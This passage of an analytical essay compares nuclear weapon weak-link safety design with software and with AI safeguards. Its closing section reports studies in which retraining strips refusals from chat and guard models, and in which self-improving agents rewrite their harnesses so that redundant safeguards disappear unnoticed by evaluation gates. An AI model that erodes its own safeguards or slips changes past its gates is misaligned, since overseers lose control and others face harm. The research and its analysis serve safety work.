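The calculation is also weak at the extreme tails of its distributions. If a capacitor's limit follows a bell curve with an average of 310°C and a standard deviation of 8°C, as in the 2007 example, about one capacitor in 3.5 million has a limit above 350°C. No test programme will ever check that figure. A limit that high is more likely to result from a manufacturing mistake. Suppose one capacitor in 10,000 contains the wrong plastic and does not melt in time. In a fire that is certain to defeat the strong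 link, a weapon with one weak link then has a PLOAS of about one in 10,000, however small the probability would be with properly made parts.

All of this favours the physical argument, in which a low-melting part sits beside a high-melting one and has to fail first in any fire. But that argument also depends on unstated quantities. The parts must be close enough that their temperatures cannot differ by more than the gap between their limits, and the weak link must fail within a certain time of getting hot. A designer who had never calculated the effect of a one-minute delay might not think to measure the delay. Donnell himself accepts that some aspects of real designs never achieve the perfection that "assured safety" implies, and someone then has to judge how large the shortfall is.

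The calculations are therefore most persuasive when they reveal a problem with a design. A PLOAS of 4 per cent under reasonable assumptions is a good reason to change the design, even if the true figure might be 1 or 10 per cent. A PLOAS of 10⁻¹² is much weaker evidence of safety, because the chance that the model has left something out is surely greater than that. It shows only that the modelled sequence of failures is not the main danger if the assumptions hold.

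The formulas account for all the links being in the same fire, through the temperature curves, but they treat each link's failure limit as independent of the others. This is the assumption most likely to fail in a way that matters. Two weak links made from the same batch of plastic would break it. In the worked example, adding a second weak link that could disable the weapon on its own cuts PLOAS from 3.7 to 0.7 per cent, provided the links' limits are independent. If both links came from one batch and always had the same limit, PLOAS would stay at 3.7 per cent.

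Similarly, with two identical pairs, if both members of each pair always fail together, the four links behave like two, and the most favourable definition gives 1/2 instead of 1/6. The factory can at least record and avoid shared batches. A crash, however, might bend a strong link, tear the weak link away from it and start the fire. That would change the limits and the temperature curves together, and a calculation based on undamaged parts would miss all three effects of the crash.

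## Crush, electrical damage and combined accidents

A capacitor that melts at 300°F can protect a weapon only if the accident heats the capacitor to that temperature. If a bomb hits a hillside without catching fire, the impact may damage its switches and leave the capacitor working.

In 1972 Sandia Laboratories listed the accident conditions that weapon requirements had begun to include: fire, crushing, severe shock, lightning, flooding and fragments. Only a fire is likely to heat a capacitor all the way through, but the others can still defeat isolation. Crushing may force a switch's contacts together. In a strong link that senses acceleration, a shock may break the mechanism, and fluid may leak out if the case bends. Tumbling can imitate the steady acceleration of a launch, so it may operate the link even if nothing is damaged.

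### A power line, then a fire

In the first of Wolfgang's two hypothetical road accidents, the crash has bypassed the on/off switch and a live power line lies across the weapon, but nothing is burning. The two strong links alone must meet the one-in-a-million limit for accidents, and they barely do. If the crash had also forced one strong link closed, the probability would be one in a thousand. The weak link, a capacitor, would not lower it, because without a fire the capacitor still works.

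In the second accident the truck's fuel burns as well, and the protection changes as the fire goes on.

| Stage of the fire | Strong links | Weak link | What protects the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Hold, at 1 in 1,000 each | Still works | The strong links |
| Middle | Hold, at 1 in 1,000 each | Permanently failed | Both |
| Late | Unknown | Permanently failed | The weak link |

Wolfgang's diagram attributes the whole one-in-a-million figure in the late stage to the weak link, a demanding standard for a single part. Engineers cannot verify a probability that low by testing capacitors, any more than by testing switches, so they have to base it on the physics of melting and the factory's control over its materials.

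Wolfgang describes only these two accidents, but a third is easy to imagine. If the truck rolled over and crushed the strong links until their contacts closed, while the power line was live and there was no fire, the weapon would lose isolation with its weak link still working. It would no longer have assured safety, although it would not necessarily detonate.

In principle, Brewer's design procedure covers this case. It requires a weak link wherever a strong link or barrier can fail, and the weak link must disable the weapon first. For this accident, the weak link would have to respond to crushing.

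### A weak link for crushing

Such a part would have to break permanently under a smaller load than the one that closes the strong link's contacts. Plummer and Greenwood trace the term "weak link" to the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The saying holds for a chain because every link carries the same pull, but parts inside a weapon seldom carry the same load.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an essential part breaks at 20 kilonewtons, about the weight of two tonnes, and the strong link beside it holds until 100. A flat plate squeezes both by the same distance, so each carries a load in proportion to its stiffness. If the strong link is ten times as stiff, then at the moment it fails the load on the weak part is

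100 / 10 = 10 kilonewtons

which is half of what would break it. The weak part fails too late whenever the strong link is more than five times as stiff. A stiffer, more brittle weak part would do better. But if the corner of a concrete block presses on the strong link alone, the weak part carries almost no load, however fragile it is.

Temperature is a common stressor, meaning that as it rises, it drives both the weak link and the strong link towards failure. Heat also spreads from a hot part to its cooler neighbours. But mechanical load acts in a particular direction and at a particular point of contact, so two parts placed side by side may not both be subjected to it.

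Normal use can also make a weak link hard to design. A fuel fire is much hotter than the hottest normal day, so designers can choose a melting point between the two. But a nuclear artillery shell has to work after being fired from a gun, which is a harder shock than many accidents would produce. A part fragile enough to break in a road crash would also break when the gun fired.

Plummer and Greenwood name only thermal weak links, and Donnell, Wolfgang and Brewer's slides include none for crushing. Sandia Laboratories suggested parts of the firing set's power electronics as further weak links, but did not say which stress would disable them. Weapons may contain mechanical weak links that Sandia has never described publicly, though these sources contain no evidence of any.

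Sandia studies mechanical accidents. In one test, a rocket sled carried a mock B61-12 bomb down a 10,000-foot track and drove it nose-first into a steel and concrete wall so that engineers could examine the features that prevent an accidental nuclear detonation (Holmes, 2016). *Surety Technical Basis Development* (Pasik, 2015) includes more ordinary hazards, such as a worker who trips while carrying a tool. A test like the sled run can show that isolation survives a particular impact. To show an order of failure, engineers would need an impact hard enough to break the strong link, and would have to establish that something essential broke first.

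### Electrical overload and ways around the switches

A more basic difficulty in designing an electrical weak link is that the most dangerous stray energy may not be an overload. If a damaged power supply charges the firing capacitor to its ordinary working voltage, no part that survives normal firing will break. Designers have to keep such energy out or ensure that no other source in the weapon can produce it.

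An electrical weak link, then, could at most guard against voltages and currents above the normal range. It would have to fail before the surge reached the detonators, and a surge is much faster than a fire. It would also be hard to place, because a part inside the exclusion region receives no surge until isolation has already failed, and a surge might bypass a part outside it.

The surge protection described in open sources differs from a weak link, which has to fail permanently. *Electrical Breakdown in Lightning Arrestor Connector (LAC) Devices*, by Hjalmarson, Kambour and Peneda, describes connectors that give lightning a conducting path to ground. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories list tolerance of multiple strikes among the features of these devices. The fuses that Sandia added to the W72 warhead are not weak links either, and none of the papers cited here names a weak link for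 electrical overload. Protection against lightning therefore seems to depend on isolation. In Sandia's *Lightning lab*, a senior manager describes a direct strike as a threat to the requirement that weapons never function without authorisation.

High voltage can also jump the gap between a strong link's open contacts. This weakness led to the later magnetic switches. A surge that jumps one pair of contacts may well jump the next. If so, multiplying two failure probabilities of one in a thousand underestimates the chance that both fail.

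Parts that use different mechanisms can still fail from a common cause. Brewer gives the example of a lightning strike that shorts one part, burns another, melts a third and drives a solenoid in a fourth to an unsafe position.

Damaged wiring may provide a path around the strong links. Sandia Laboratories acknowledged that adding more switches in series does not rule out a short circuit that bypasses all of them. It proposed placing a component between the two strong links to convert direct current into the pulsating current that the firing set needs. Direct current that bypassed both switches would then reach the firing set in the wrong form. This design is an example of incompatibility, and it works whether or not the weak link has failed.

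### Damage in the worst order

If a fire melts the capacitor and wreckage then crushes the strong links, the capacitor can no longer fire the weapon when isolation fails. If the collapse comes first, the weapon lacks assured safety until the fire has melted the capacitor. Melting it takes about 6 minutes at 40°F a minute and 46 minutes at 5°F a minute, the two heating rates used earlier. Firefighters who put the fire out sooner would leave the weapon with a working capacitor and crushed strong links.

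Engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory study how weapons and components perform under several stresses at once. They could not try every sequence, however. The six conditions on the 1972 list can occur in

6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720

different orders, even if each happens exactly once and at a single severity.

A crash may also tear the firing set, including its capacitor, away from the explosive package, so it no longer matters whether the capacitor works. But the break may expose the detonator cables, and lightning or a power line could then fire the detonators directly.

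Sandia Laboratories recommended that any such separation permanently disrupt the detonator circuits and disconnect the detonators from one another, so that lightning could not reach them all from a single point. This is probably the closest these papers come to a mechanical weak link, although the 1972 paper does not call it one. The force that exposed the cables would also break the circuits, without needing a sensor or a power supply. But this measure would help only if the weapon came apart. A crash that exposed the cables but left them connected would still leave a path to the detonators. Lawrence Livermore's movable explosive pellet addressed that danger in the two weapon types that carried it.

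Stray energy might also fire several but not all of the detonators, a case that one-point safety does not cover. Donnell reported in 2011 that no design requirements yet existed for accidental initiation at several points, though designers had to evaluate how it might happen and its consequences.

### Safety without a list of accidents

Nobody can test every combination, so Sandia tries to make safety independent of the details of an accident. In 1972 Sandia Laboratories promised "a large degree of independence" from precise definitions of accident levels. Donnell goes further, requiring a design that is "safe regardless of the accident scenario", including scenarios its designers never considered. Wolfgang says only that such a design may protect against accidents nobody has thought of.

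For fires, much of this is justified, because when the links are placed together, the order in which they fail depends little on how severe the fire is. But safety still depends on the other stresses that come with the fire, since one of them may defeat isolation before heat has disabled the weapon.

Plummer and Greenwood require strong links to keep working only until the accident exceeds specified critical levels. According to Donnell, a weapon's safety specification covers a range of conditions that includes those the Defense Department specifies. Designers can draw up such a range without describing how any particular crash unfolds, but they still have to decide which stresses to include and how severe each may become. Brewer's wording, the "fewest number of specific environment assumptions", is more accurate because some assumptions remain.

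The best case for independence from scenarios concerns the unique signal that opens a strong link. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, call the response of the equipment that carries this signal "unknown and unknowable" in an accident. They warn that it is not random, because the layout of a cable or circuit board makes some responses likelier than others. With 24 pulses of two kinds, the number of possible patterns is

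2²⁴ = 16,777,216

so a random source would have about one chance in 17 million of producing the right one. A damaged circuit might instead repeat the same pulse over and over. Designers therefore choose patterns that a wide range of such biased sources would be even less likely to produce than a random one.

This argument holds without a description of the accident, provided that equipment along the way passes on one pulse at a time and never stores the pattern. If a computer held all 24 pulses, a fault that triggered a single command might send the whole sequence. Weak links offer no comparable protection against unforeseen accidents, because they help only if the accident produces the stress that disables them.

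### Explosions, plutonium and deliberate misuse

A weak link that fails as intended still leaves the high explosive in place. A fire could melt the capacitor before isolation fails and then set off the explosive, scattering plutonium. A melted capacitor therefore does not meet the standard in Brewer's procedure, which requires the weak link to make the weapon incapable of "an accidental explosion of any kind" before isolation fails.

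Weak links do not affect the risk of scattering plutonium, so engineers have had to reduce it in other ways. In 1971 a Sandia committee that included Stevens ranked contamination second only to nuclear detonation as a safety priority, and identified transport and aircraft standing on alert as the most notable threats. A joint Sandia and Los Alamos group then examined seven design approaches and in April 1972 recommended that the next high-yield bomb use insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Later, when a study found that aircraft crashes were the main danger in transport, the government stopped shipping plutonium-bearing weapons by air.

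Weak links also do not prevent deliberate misuse. The capacitor in a stolen, undamaged weapon still works. According to Spray and Cooper, the unique signal's pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, since it is meant only to be one that an accident will not produce. Someone who knows the pattern and has suitable equipment could send it on purpose. Coded locks and guards are meant to prevent that, and Donnell notes separate requirements for them.

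People can also defeat barriers that would hold in an accident. Stevens recounts a 1970 safety review of the Polaris A3 missile in which some members worried that a knowledgeable crewman could tamper with metal shields around the launch circuits and cause the missile to fly. After the Navy proposed some fixes, all of them dropped the objection except Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission. A demonstration then showed that the shields were relatively easy to penetrate, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes across the fleet.

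## Whether software can have a guaranteed order of failure

In many machines, a program controls when a valve opens or a motor starts. If an accident disables the program's safety checks, the machine may act when it shouldn't. A designer could try to apply the weak-link method by making sure that something the program needs fails permanently before the checks do. Software has the advantage that every copy of a program is identical, so there are no bad batches, but it otherwise meets the conditions for a weak link poorly.

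A weak link must be necessary for the system to work, but a copy of a program works as well as the original. If the copy on a damaged computer is deleted, the one on a backup server still works. A crash is also seldom permanent, the same defect as in a circuit breaker that resets. The computer's storage still holds the code, and many systems restart a crashed program automatically within seconds.

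A program that shuts itself down is also an active safety feature. It needs electricity and a working processor to carry out the instruction, and an accident may take away both.

Software has no common stressor comparable to temperature. A faulty program fails on particular inputs or sequences of events, and nobody can arrange these on a scale so that one part of the program reliably fails at a lower level than another.

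Software can guarantee the order of events only while its hardware works properly. The order of failure is still the one condition where software looks promising, because a programmer can specify the exact order in which instructions run. But in a fire, what happens depends on which chip or solder joint fails first, and hardly anyone chooses the parts of an ordinary computer with that in mind.

### Processors that halt before the error gets out

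A broken processor is most dangerous when it keeps running and sends out wrong results. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) defines a fail-stop processor as one that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. At least by definition, such a processor has a guaranteed order of failure.

Real processors don't behave this way, so Schlichting and Schneider looked for designs that would do so with high probability. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, published a cheaper construction the following year and explained why there can be no perfect one. Any real machine has a finite number of parts, so some finite number of failures could disable all of its error detection. Schneider therefore describes a "k-fail-stop" processor, a group of ordinary computers that together behave like a fail-stop processor unless k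 + 1 or more of them fail. It consists of:

- k + 1 processors that all run the same program
- 2k + 1 processors that each store a copy of the results

To tolerate one failure takes two program processors and three storage processors, or five in all. (The paper gives the general total as 3k + 1, but the two numbers add up to 3k + 2.)

The rest of the system can see results only by reading them from storage. Whenever the program produces a result, each program processor sends it to all the storage processors, which compare the versions and record the result if they match. If the versions differ or one is missing, the storage processors mark the group as failed, accept no further changes, and order the program processors to halt.

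If one of the two program processors calculates a wrong valve setting, the two versions differ and neither reaches the valve. The broken processor might not halt when ordered to, but this does no harm as long as its output can reach the valve only through storage. If an engineer had also wired that processor directly to the valve, the scheme would offer no protection.

Schneider's construction makes no assumption about how a processor fails. The processor may stop, produce nonsense or send different results to different storage processors. This resembles Sandia's aim of making safety independent of the details of an accident. However, the guarantee depends on how many processors fail, and that depends on the accident, since one fire can heat all five computers in a room.

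A programming mistake defeats the scheme more easily. If k is 10, eleven processors run the same faulty program and send the same wrong result, which the storage processors accept. The scheme also requires synchronised clocks and a network that delivers messages uncorrupted and identifies their senders, and a crash could damage that network.

Fail-stop processors differ from weak links mainly in their purpose. They halt so that other processors can read the stored results and take over the work. A system that needs N processors and must survive f failures uses N + f. Schneider also proposes returning the processors from a halted group to service once they pass diagnostic tests, since most of them are probably sound. This is sensible for keeping a computer system running, but the equivalent in a weapon would be fitting spare capacitors to take over from the ones designed to fail permanently.

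### Destroying a key

Destroying a cryptographic key is a better way to disable a program permanently. A key is a string of bits that a computer needs to decrypt data or to sign a message so that others can verify its origin. Organisations already dispose of encrypted disks through "cryptographic erase", which destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. The current American guidance on this is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2025.

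In the public draft from that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard explain that recovering the data without the key is as hard as guessing the key or breaking the cipher, whichever is easier. A 128-bit key has

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible values. A computer trying a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to go through them all. Erasing the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the disk. The loss is permanent for a mathematical reason and would remain so unless somebody found a shortcut through the cipher.

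Cryptographic erase is permanent only if no copy of the key survives. The draft recommends the method when the owner encrypted all the data before storing it, knows where the key is and can destroy every copy. Someone could later recover the data with a copy kept in a backup or in escrow (where a third party holds it for emergencies). The draft therefore advises against trusting the method on devices whose keys have been copied in this way unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it has kept the keys.

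This confidence is harder to get with software encryption, which typically keeps keys in the file system or somewhere else other software can reach. Overwriting the key may not remove it either, because flash storage spreads writes across spare cells. The new data may go into a different cell and leave the old key in one the user cannot address. NIST (2025) lists guidance on sanitising keys, and on when externally managed keys may be acceptable, among the additions in the final version.

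A designer could avoid stored copies by keeping the key only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, though not immediately. The usual memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away over seconds at room temperature and much more slowly in the cold, so the key may still be readable after a quick restart. Many operating systems also write a copy of memory to disk when a program crashes, to help engineers find the cause. If that copy includes the key, an accident that crashes the program also saves the key to disk.

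NIST's guidance is about keeping data secret, whereas a weak link has to stop a machine from acting. If a program were encrypted on disk, destroying the key would prevent the computer from loading it again, but a copy already in memory is unencrypted and would keep running. The machine must therefore be designed so that every dangerous action requires the key.

### A controller with one key

A hypothetical controller operates a valve that must stay closed while the pressure is high. One memory chip holds both a single private key and the controller's safety checks, which compare the pressure with a limit. To open the valve, the controller signs a command with the key. An electronic lock on the valve holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one, so the lock contains no second copy of the private key. Each command carries a number that the lock accepts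 only once, so an old command cannot be reused.

The key acts as the weak link and the checks as the strong link. Assured safety is lost if the checks fail while the key still works.

| Event | Key | Safety checks | Does the key fail first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Usually damaged later | Usually damaged first | No |
| Power loss | Fades within seconds, or later if cold | Fade at about the same time | Near enough, since nothing is running |
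| Software fault | Intact | Failed | No |
| Restored backup | Works again | May be damaged or out of date | Its failure does not last |

In a fire, the two always have nearly the same temperature, because they share a chip. This would be ideal for a capacitor and a steel switch that fail hundreds of degrees apart. But the key and the checks are both patterns of charge in the same kind of memory cell, so there is no gap between their limits. Suppose the key takes up 256 bits and the checks 100 kilobytes, which is 819,200 bits. If heat corrupts bits at random, the chance that the first corrupted bit belongs to the key is

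256 / (256 + 819,200) = 1 in 3,201

The first error is therefore almost certain to occur in the checks. Most single errors there would have no effect or crash the program, but a few could make the controller treat a high pressure as a low one.

A designer can improve these odds by making the signing key depend on the code of the checks. For each command, the controller could calculate the key afresh by hashing that code together with a secret value. A hash function's output changes completely if a single input bit changes, so corrupting the checks would also spoil the signature. Similarly, Lawrence Livermore's explosive pellet is part of a strong link and also serves as the weak link. This design doesn't fully guarantee the order of failure in software, because a bit could change after the controller calculates the key and before it runs the checks. Heat could also short a transistor in the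 lock and open the valve without a signature.

A power cut is the easiest case, because the controller cannot sign anything without electricity and has lost its key when the power returns. But power cuts are part of normal service, which a weak link is supposed to survive. After a few of them, the plant's operators would probably want a battery for the memory or a spare copy of the key, and either would weaken the protection.

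Suppose the software fault is a pressure limit that a programmer typed as 100 bar instead of 10. The checks would approve dangerous pressures while the key still worked. Calculating the key from the code wouldn't help, because the faulty code hasn't changed since the designer installed it and so still produces the correct key. A second program could watch for faults and erase the key, but it would have to recognise the fault and be working at the time.

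The risk from a backup of the key depends on who or what restores it. An engineer who types the key in again is a security problem, as is a technician who replaces a melted capacitor. But many systems automatically reload a failed program from a saved image of its memory. If the image contains the key, the controller can recover the key during the accident without anyone's help.

### What a proof of failure order covers

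A formal proof can establish an order of events inside a program for every possible input, which tests can't do. *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (Epifanovskaya, 2022) gives the example of a program with four variables, each with 2³² possible values. Trying all 2¹²⁸ combinations at a thousand a second would take about 10²⁸ years.

Suppose the valve controller has a maintenance mode that switches off the safety checks, and the designer wants the key gone by then. The program erases the key in one instruction and switches off the checks in a later one:

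checks on, key present → checks on, key erased → checks off, key erased

The dangerous state is "checks off, key present". To prove that the program never reaches it, however long it runs, the designer shows that the program does not start there and that no instruction leads there from any state the program can reach.

The proof assumes that the only possible steps are the program's own instructions. If the designer adds a step in which heat corrupts the memory and switches off the checks, the controller can go directly from its starting state to the dangerous one, and the theorem no longer holds. The original proof contained no error, but it assumed that memory keeps its contents.

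The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can also change the order. Some compilers remove an instruction to erase a value if the program never reads that value again, because the erasure seems unnecessary. A proof about the source code would not cover this change, so it is safer to prove properties of the compiled program.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's AI model Claude produced the proofs in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each tested program exits normally, without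 a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs.

The work took a few weeks, whereas such proofs used to take experts years, so the effort required is no longer a good reason to leave a program's order of events unproved. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than the RISC-V processors in Anthropic's work but much more widely used.

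None of these theorems is about the order in which damaged parts fail. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V machine running Linux that behaves as the model describes, but a chip in a fire may not behave that way.

Sandia has worked on adding damage to the model. In *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues start with a simple abstract model of a digital control and prove that it meets its safety requirements. They then add detail in stages, each with a "proof obligation" to show that the requirements still hold. For accidents, they simulate a circuit's electrical behaviour under a physical insult such as radiation, record which digital values it upsets and add those upsets to the formal model. This is the kind of step missing from the maintenance-mode proof.

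The proof then depends on the simulation, which could cover a fire only if engineers knew how the chip's memory cells and logic misbehave at each temperature. For a capacitor used as a weak link, they need to know only how one material melts. A chip has millions of cells, and its manufacturer did not design them to fail in any particular order.

A theorem can also be valid but useless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof checker cannot determine whether the model matches the real program or whether the theorem expresses what the designer wanted. The paper cites an AI system that had to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became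 provable.

A theorem about failure order could go wrong in the same way. "If the checks have failed, the key is already gone" is trivially true in a model where the checks cannot fail. Anthropic's proofs are probably less exposed to this problem, because the properties to prove came from existing tests and the proofs concern the compiled code. A designer who wanted to prove failure order would have to write the property from scratch.

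### Proof in place of physical law

Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Surety* ranks systems by how much confidence they deserve. It reserves the highest of its four levels, where it places modern nuclear weapons, for systems that rely, as far as possible, only on "the laws of nature and mathematics". On this view, mathematics is as good a basis for confidence as physics, so a proof could give the same kind of assurance about how a program will behave as a melting point gives about when a capacitor will fail.

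Epifanovskaya argues that weapons will contain software even if safety engineers would rather avoid it, because new aircraft communicate with their weapons digitally. Engineers can also correct software by changing a few lines, while a new custom chip can take months. But ordinary testing cannot show that software meets Walske's limits, so Epifanovskaya wants designers to write all nuclear weapon software from the start in a form that they can analyse mathematically.

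Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that designers of nuclear systems should minimise software wherever hardware offers more assurance. She credits the absence of accidental detonations to isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and to simple mechanical devices that can provide very high assurance. She accepts that software can be good, and praises the Space Shuttle's flight software for its extraordinarily low error rate. She attributes that to careful work on requirements, which many developers now skip.

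Leveson's main objection is that many modern accidents happen without any component failing. The Mars Polar Lander's legs produced brief false signals when they deployed during descent, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early. In another case, a Navy pilot on a ferry flight fired a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software substituted a live missile in a better position.

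Engineers could have proved that the lander's software met its requirements, and the spacecraft would still have crashed. A better model could have included the false signals, but only if somebody had thought to add them. Weak links would not have helped either, because nothing was overheating or breaking.

Comparing a proof to a physical law is fair while the hardware is sound. The proof may even be the stronger of the two, since a theorem doesn't age or vary from batch to batch. But a theorem about a program applies only while the machine behaves like the model, and weak links are designed for accidents, when it may not. Plastic melts in a fire whether or not anyone has modelled it correctly. Epifanovskaya's argument is therefore convincing for software that a weapon will contain anyway, and Leveson's is convincing for the last barrier against detonation.

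### A part that melts beneath the program

A designer can keep the program and add a physical weak link to the circuit it controls. In the valve controller, the current that opens the valve could pass through a thermal cut-off, a part that melts at a set temperature and permanently breaks the circuit. Once it has melted, neither a copied program nor a restored key can open the valve. This works only if the valve stays closed without current and no other source can supply that current.

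Mounting the cut-off against the processor would keep the two at similar temperatures, but their temperature limits are close together. Suppose normal service reaches 70°C and the manufacturer guarantees the processor up to 125°C. A cut-off that melts at 100°C has a margin of 30°C above normal service, for reliability, and only 25°C below the processor's limit, for uneven heating. Heat that reached the processor slightly before the cut-off could corrupt the program while the valve still had power. The limits of the links in Donnell's notional weapon are 800°F (about 440°C) apart.

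A better design would not depend on when the processor fails. A mechanical strong link could block the current until it receives its unique signal, and the cut-off, placed beside it, would only have to melt before the strong link fails. This is essentially the arrangement in a nuclear weapon. The program would just pass on the signal, one pulse at a time, without storing the pattern.

The cut-off protects against fire even if the program behaves in ways nobody predicted. It does not protect against the mistyped pressure limit, because the valve opens when it shouldn't at room temperature. Nor does it protect against a false sensor reading, a command from an intruder who has the correct pattern, or a crash that crushes the switch without starting a fire. Any other machine that runs the same program needs its own cut-off.

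Some machines also cannot stop safely. If a controller runs the pump that cools a reactor, a part that permanently cuts off the pump's power in a fire could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

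## Whether learned models can have a guaranteed order of failure

Militaries are considering AI for tasks related to nuclear weapons, such as sifting warning data and advising commanders. Most of these systems would be learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from programmed rules. Anyone who builds such a model into a weapon system needs to know what it will still do after it has been damaged or altered.

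A learned model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In a language model such as a chatbot, the usual safeguard is a trained habit of refusing harmful requests, sometimes backed by a second model that filters what goes in. The dangerous ability is whatever the model would need to do harm if the safeguard failed, such as the skill to write a workable plan for an attack. The ability corresponds to the weak link and the safeguard to the strong link. The question is then whether, under a given stress, the dangerous ability disappears before the safeguards do. If x is the amount of stress, a designer wants

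x(ability lost) < x(safeguard lost)

however the stress builds up. A model that has lost its safeguard and kept its ability resembles a weapon whose strong links have failed while the capacitor still works.

### What could take the place of heat

In a fire, temperature is the common stressor that pushes both links towards failure. Four kinds of stress might do the same for a model:

- further training, which changes the weights
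- unfamiliar inputs, unlike anything in the training data
- compression, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run
- random hardware faults, which corrupt the weights in memory

Unfamiliar inputs are the weakest candidate. Nobody has a scale for measuring unfamiliarity, and a strange input doesn't change the model's weights, so any confusion ends with the next ordinary request. An input that gets past the model's refusals also leaves intact the ability those refusals are meant to block.

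Engineers can count the steps of further training, and the change lasts, but it tends to destroy a model's safeguards before its general abilities, which is the wrong order. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, retrained an ordinary chat model, Meta's Llama 2, on harmful questions and answers. Its harmfulness score rose from 5 per cent to almost 80, while its average on four general tests fell only from 51.6 to 50.2 per cent. One reason may be that safeguards depend on a small fraction of a model's weights, as reported in earlier work cited by *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

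### Guard models after ordinary retraining

Harmless training data can weaken safeguards too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues studied guard models, which check requests before they reach another model. A company might retrain its guard model to suit a field such as medicine or law. Hossain and colleagues imitated this by training three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions and answers. They tested each model on 20 harmful prompts before and after the training.

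| Guard model | Refused before | Refused after | Unclear answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard | 5% | 15% | 75% |

LlamaGuard was tested on only 20 prompts, and its apparent improvement is a change from one refusal to three. The researchers also sorted the answers by keyword, which probably works badly for guard models because a verdict such as "unsafe" contains none of the usual words of a refusal. Nine in ten of LlamaGuard's answers were already unclear before the retraining. A larger test of WildGuard is more convincing. Across four standard collections of harmful prompts, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent.

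Hossain and colleagues suggest that Granite Guardian collapsed because guard models concentrate their safety function in a few internal directions, which is efficient but brittle. However, they did not measure general ability, so the model may have lost its other abilities at the same time. The distance between its average internal activity for harmful and for harmless prompts fell to exactly zero, as it would if the model responded identically to every input. Such a complete breakdown could be fail-safe if the surrounding system blocks every request that lacks a clear "safe" verdict, but it would let every request through if the system treats an unclear answer as permission.

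Retraining a guard model also does not affect the abilities of the model behind it, much as a fire that heats only the strong link gives the weak link no chance to fail first. Hossain and colleagues propose a penalty during retraining that holds the important internal directions in place, and it brought Granite Guardian back to 75 per cent refusals. The penalty strengthens the guard, but it does not add a weak link that would disable the model behind it before the guard fails.

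### Redundant safeguards that disappear unnoticed

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied AI agents that improve themselves by rewriting their "harness", the written instructions and rules around a model whose weights stay fixed. An automatic gate compares each new harness with the old one on a batch of tasks and usually keeps the new one if the agent solves more tasks with it.

The agents started with four written safeguards against one kind of harm. In one test environment the harm was logging in with another user's credentials, and in the other it was deleting data still in use. The researchers measured the harm rate for all 16 combinations of safeguards, then ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gate rules. In 393 of the loops, they themselves proposed deleting the safeguards one at a time to see whether the gate would allow it.

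If either of two safeguards is enough alone, deleting one has almost no visible effect. So and colleagues call this a "masked" deletion. In the credentials tests, masked deletions added new harm in 1.6 per cent of trials, against 42 per cent for deletions that left too little protection. A gate that checked four harm tasks would notice the masked kind with a probability of only

1 − 0.984⁴ ≈ 0.06

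With a gate that checked only task success, five of six loops in the credentials environment ended above the 5 per cent limit on harm. A gate that also ran 120 harm tests on each new harness kept all six loops below the limit, but a single deletion would have pushed five of the six final harnesses over it.

The loss of safeguards became visible when the researchers moved one eroded harness to a weaker model. The original model had misused credentials in 2.5 per cent of runs with that harness, and the weaker model misused them in 57.5 per cent. Two stronger models misused them in at most 5 per cent. When all four safeguards were still in place, the weaker model misused no credentials in 80 runs.

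The weaker model completed only about 5 per cent of the ordinary tasks, compared with about 40 per cent for the original, but it could still do harm. A designer therefore can't assume that a model too weak for its job is also too weak to be dangerous. In another test, So and colleagues kept the original model and changed the tasks, which is the nearest their work comes to testing unfamiliar inputs. Harnesses from the looser gates did more harm in that test than those from a stricter one, but only by 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

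The researchers planted most of the deletions, so the results do not show how often real agents lose safeguards this way. But they show that a test of present behaviour can miss the loss entirely, much as a routine electrical test misses a capacitor whose failure temperature has gradually risen. The remedy is also similar. One gate removed each remaining safeguard in turn and checked that the others still held, and all six of its loops in the credentials environment ended protected.

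### Compression and random faults

Engineers usually compress a model by quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. The number of bits is a little like temperature because it is a single quantity, and each reduction discards information. If reducing it always made ability fail before refusal, compression could act as a common stressor, as heat does on the weak and strong links in a weapon.

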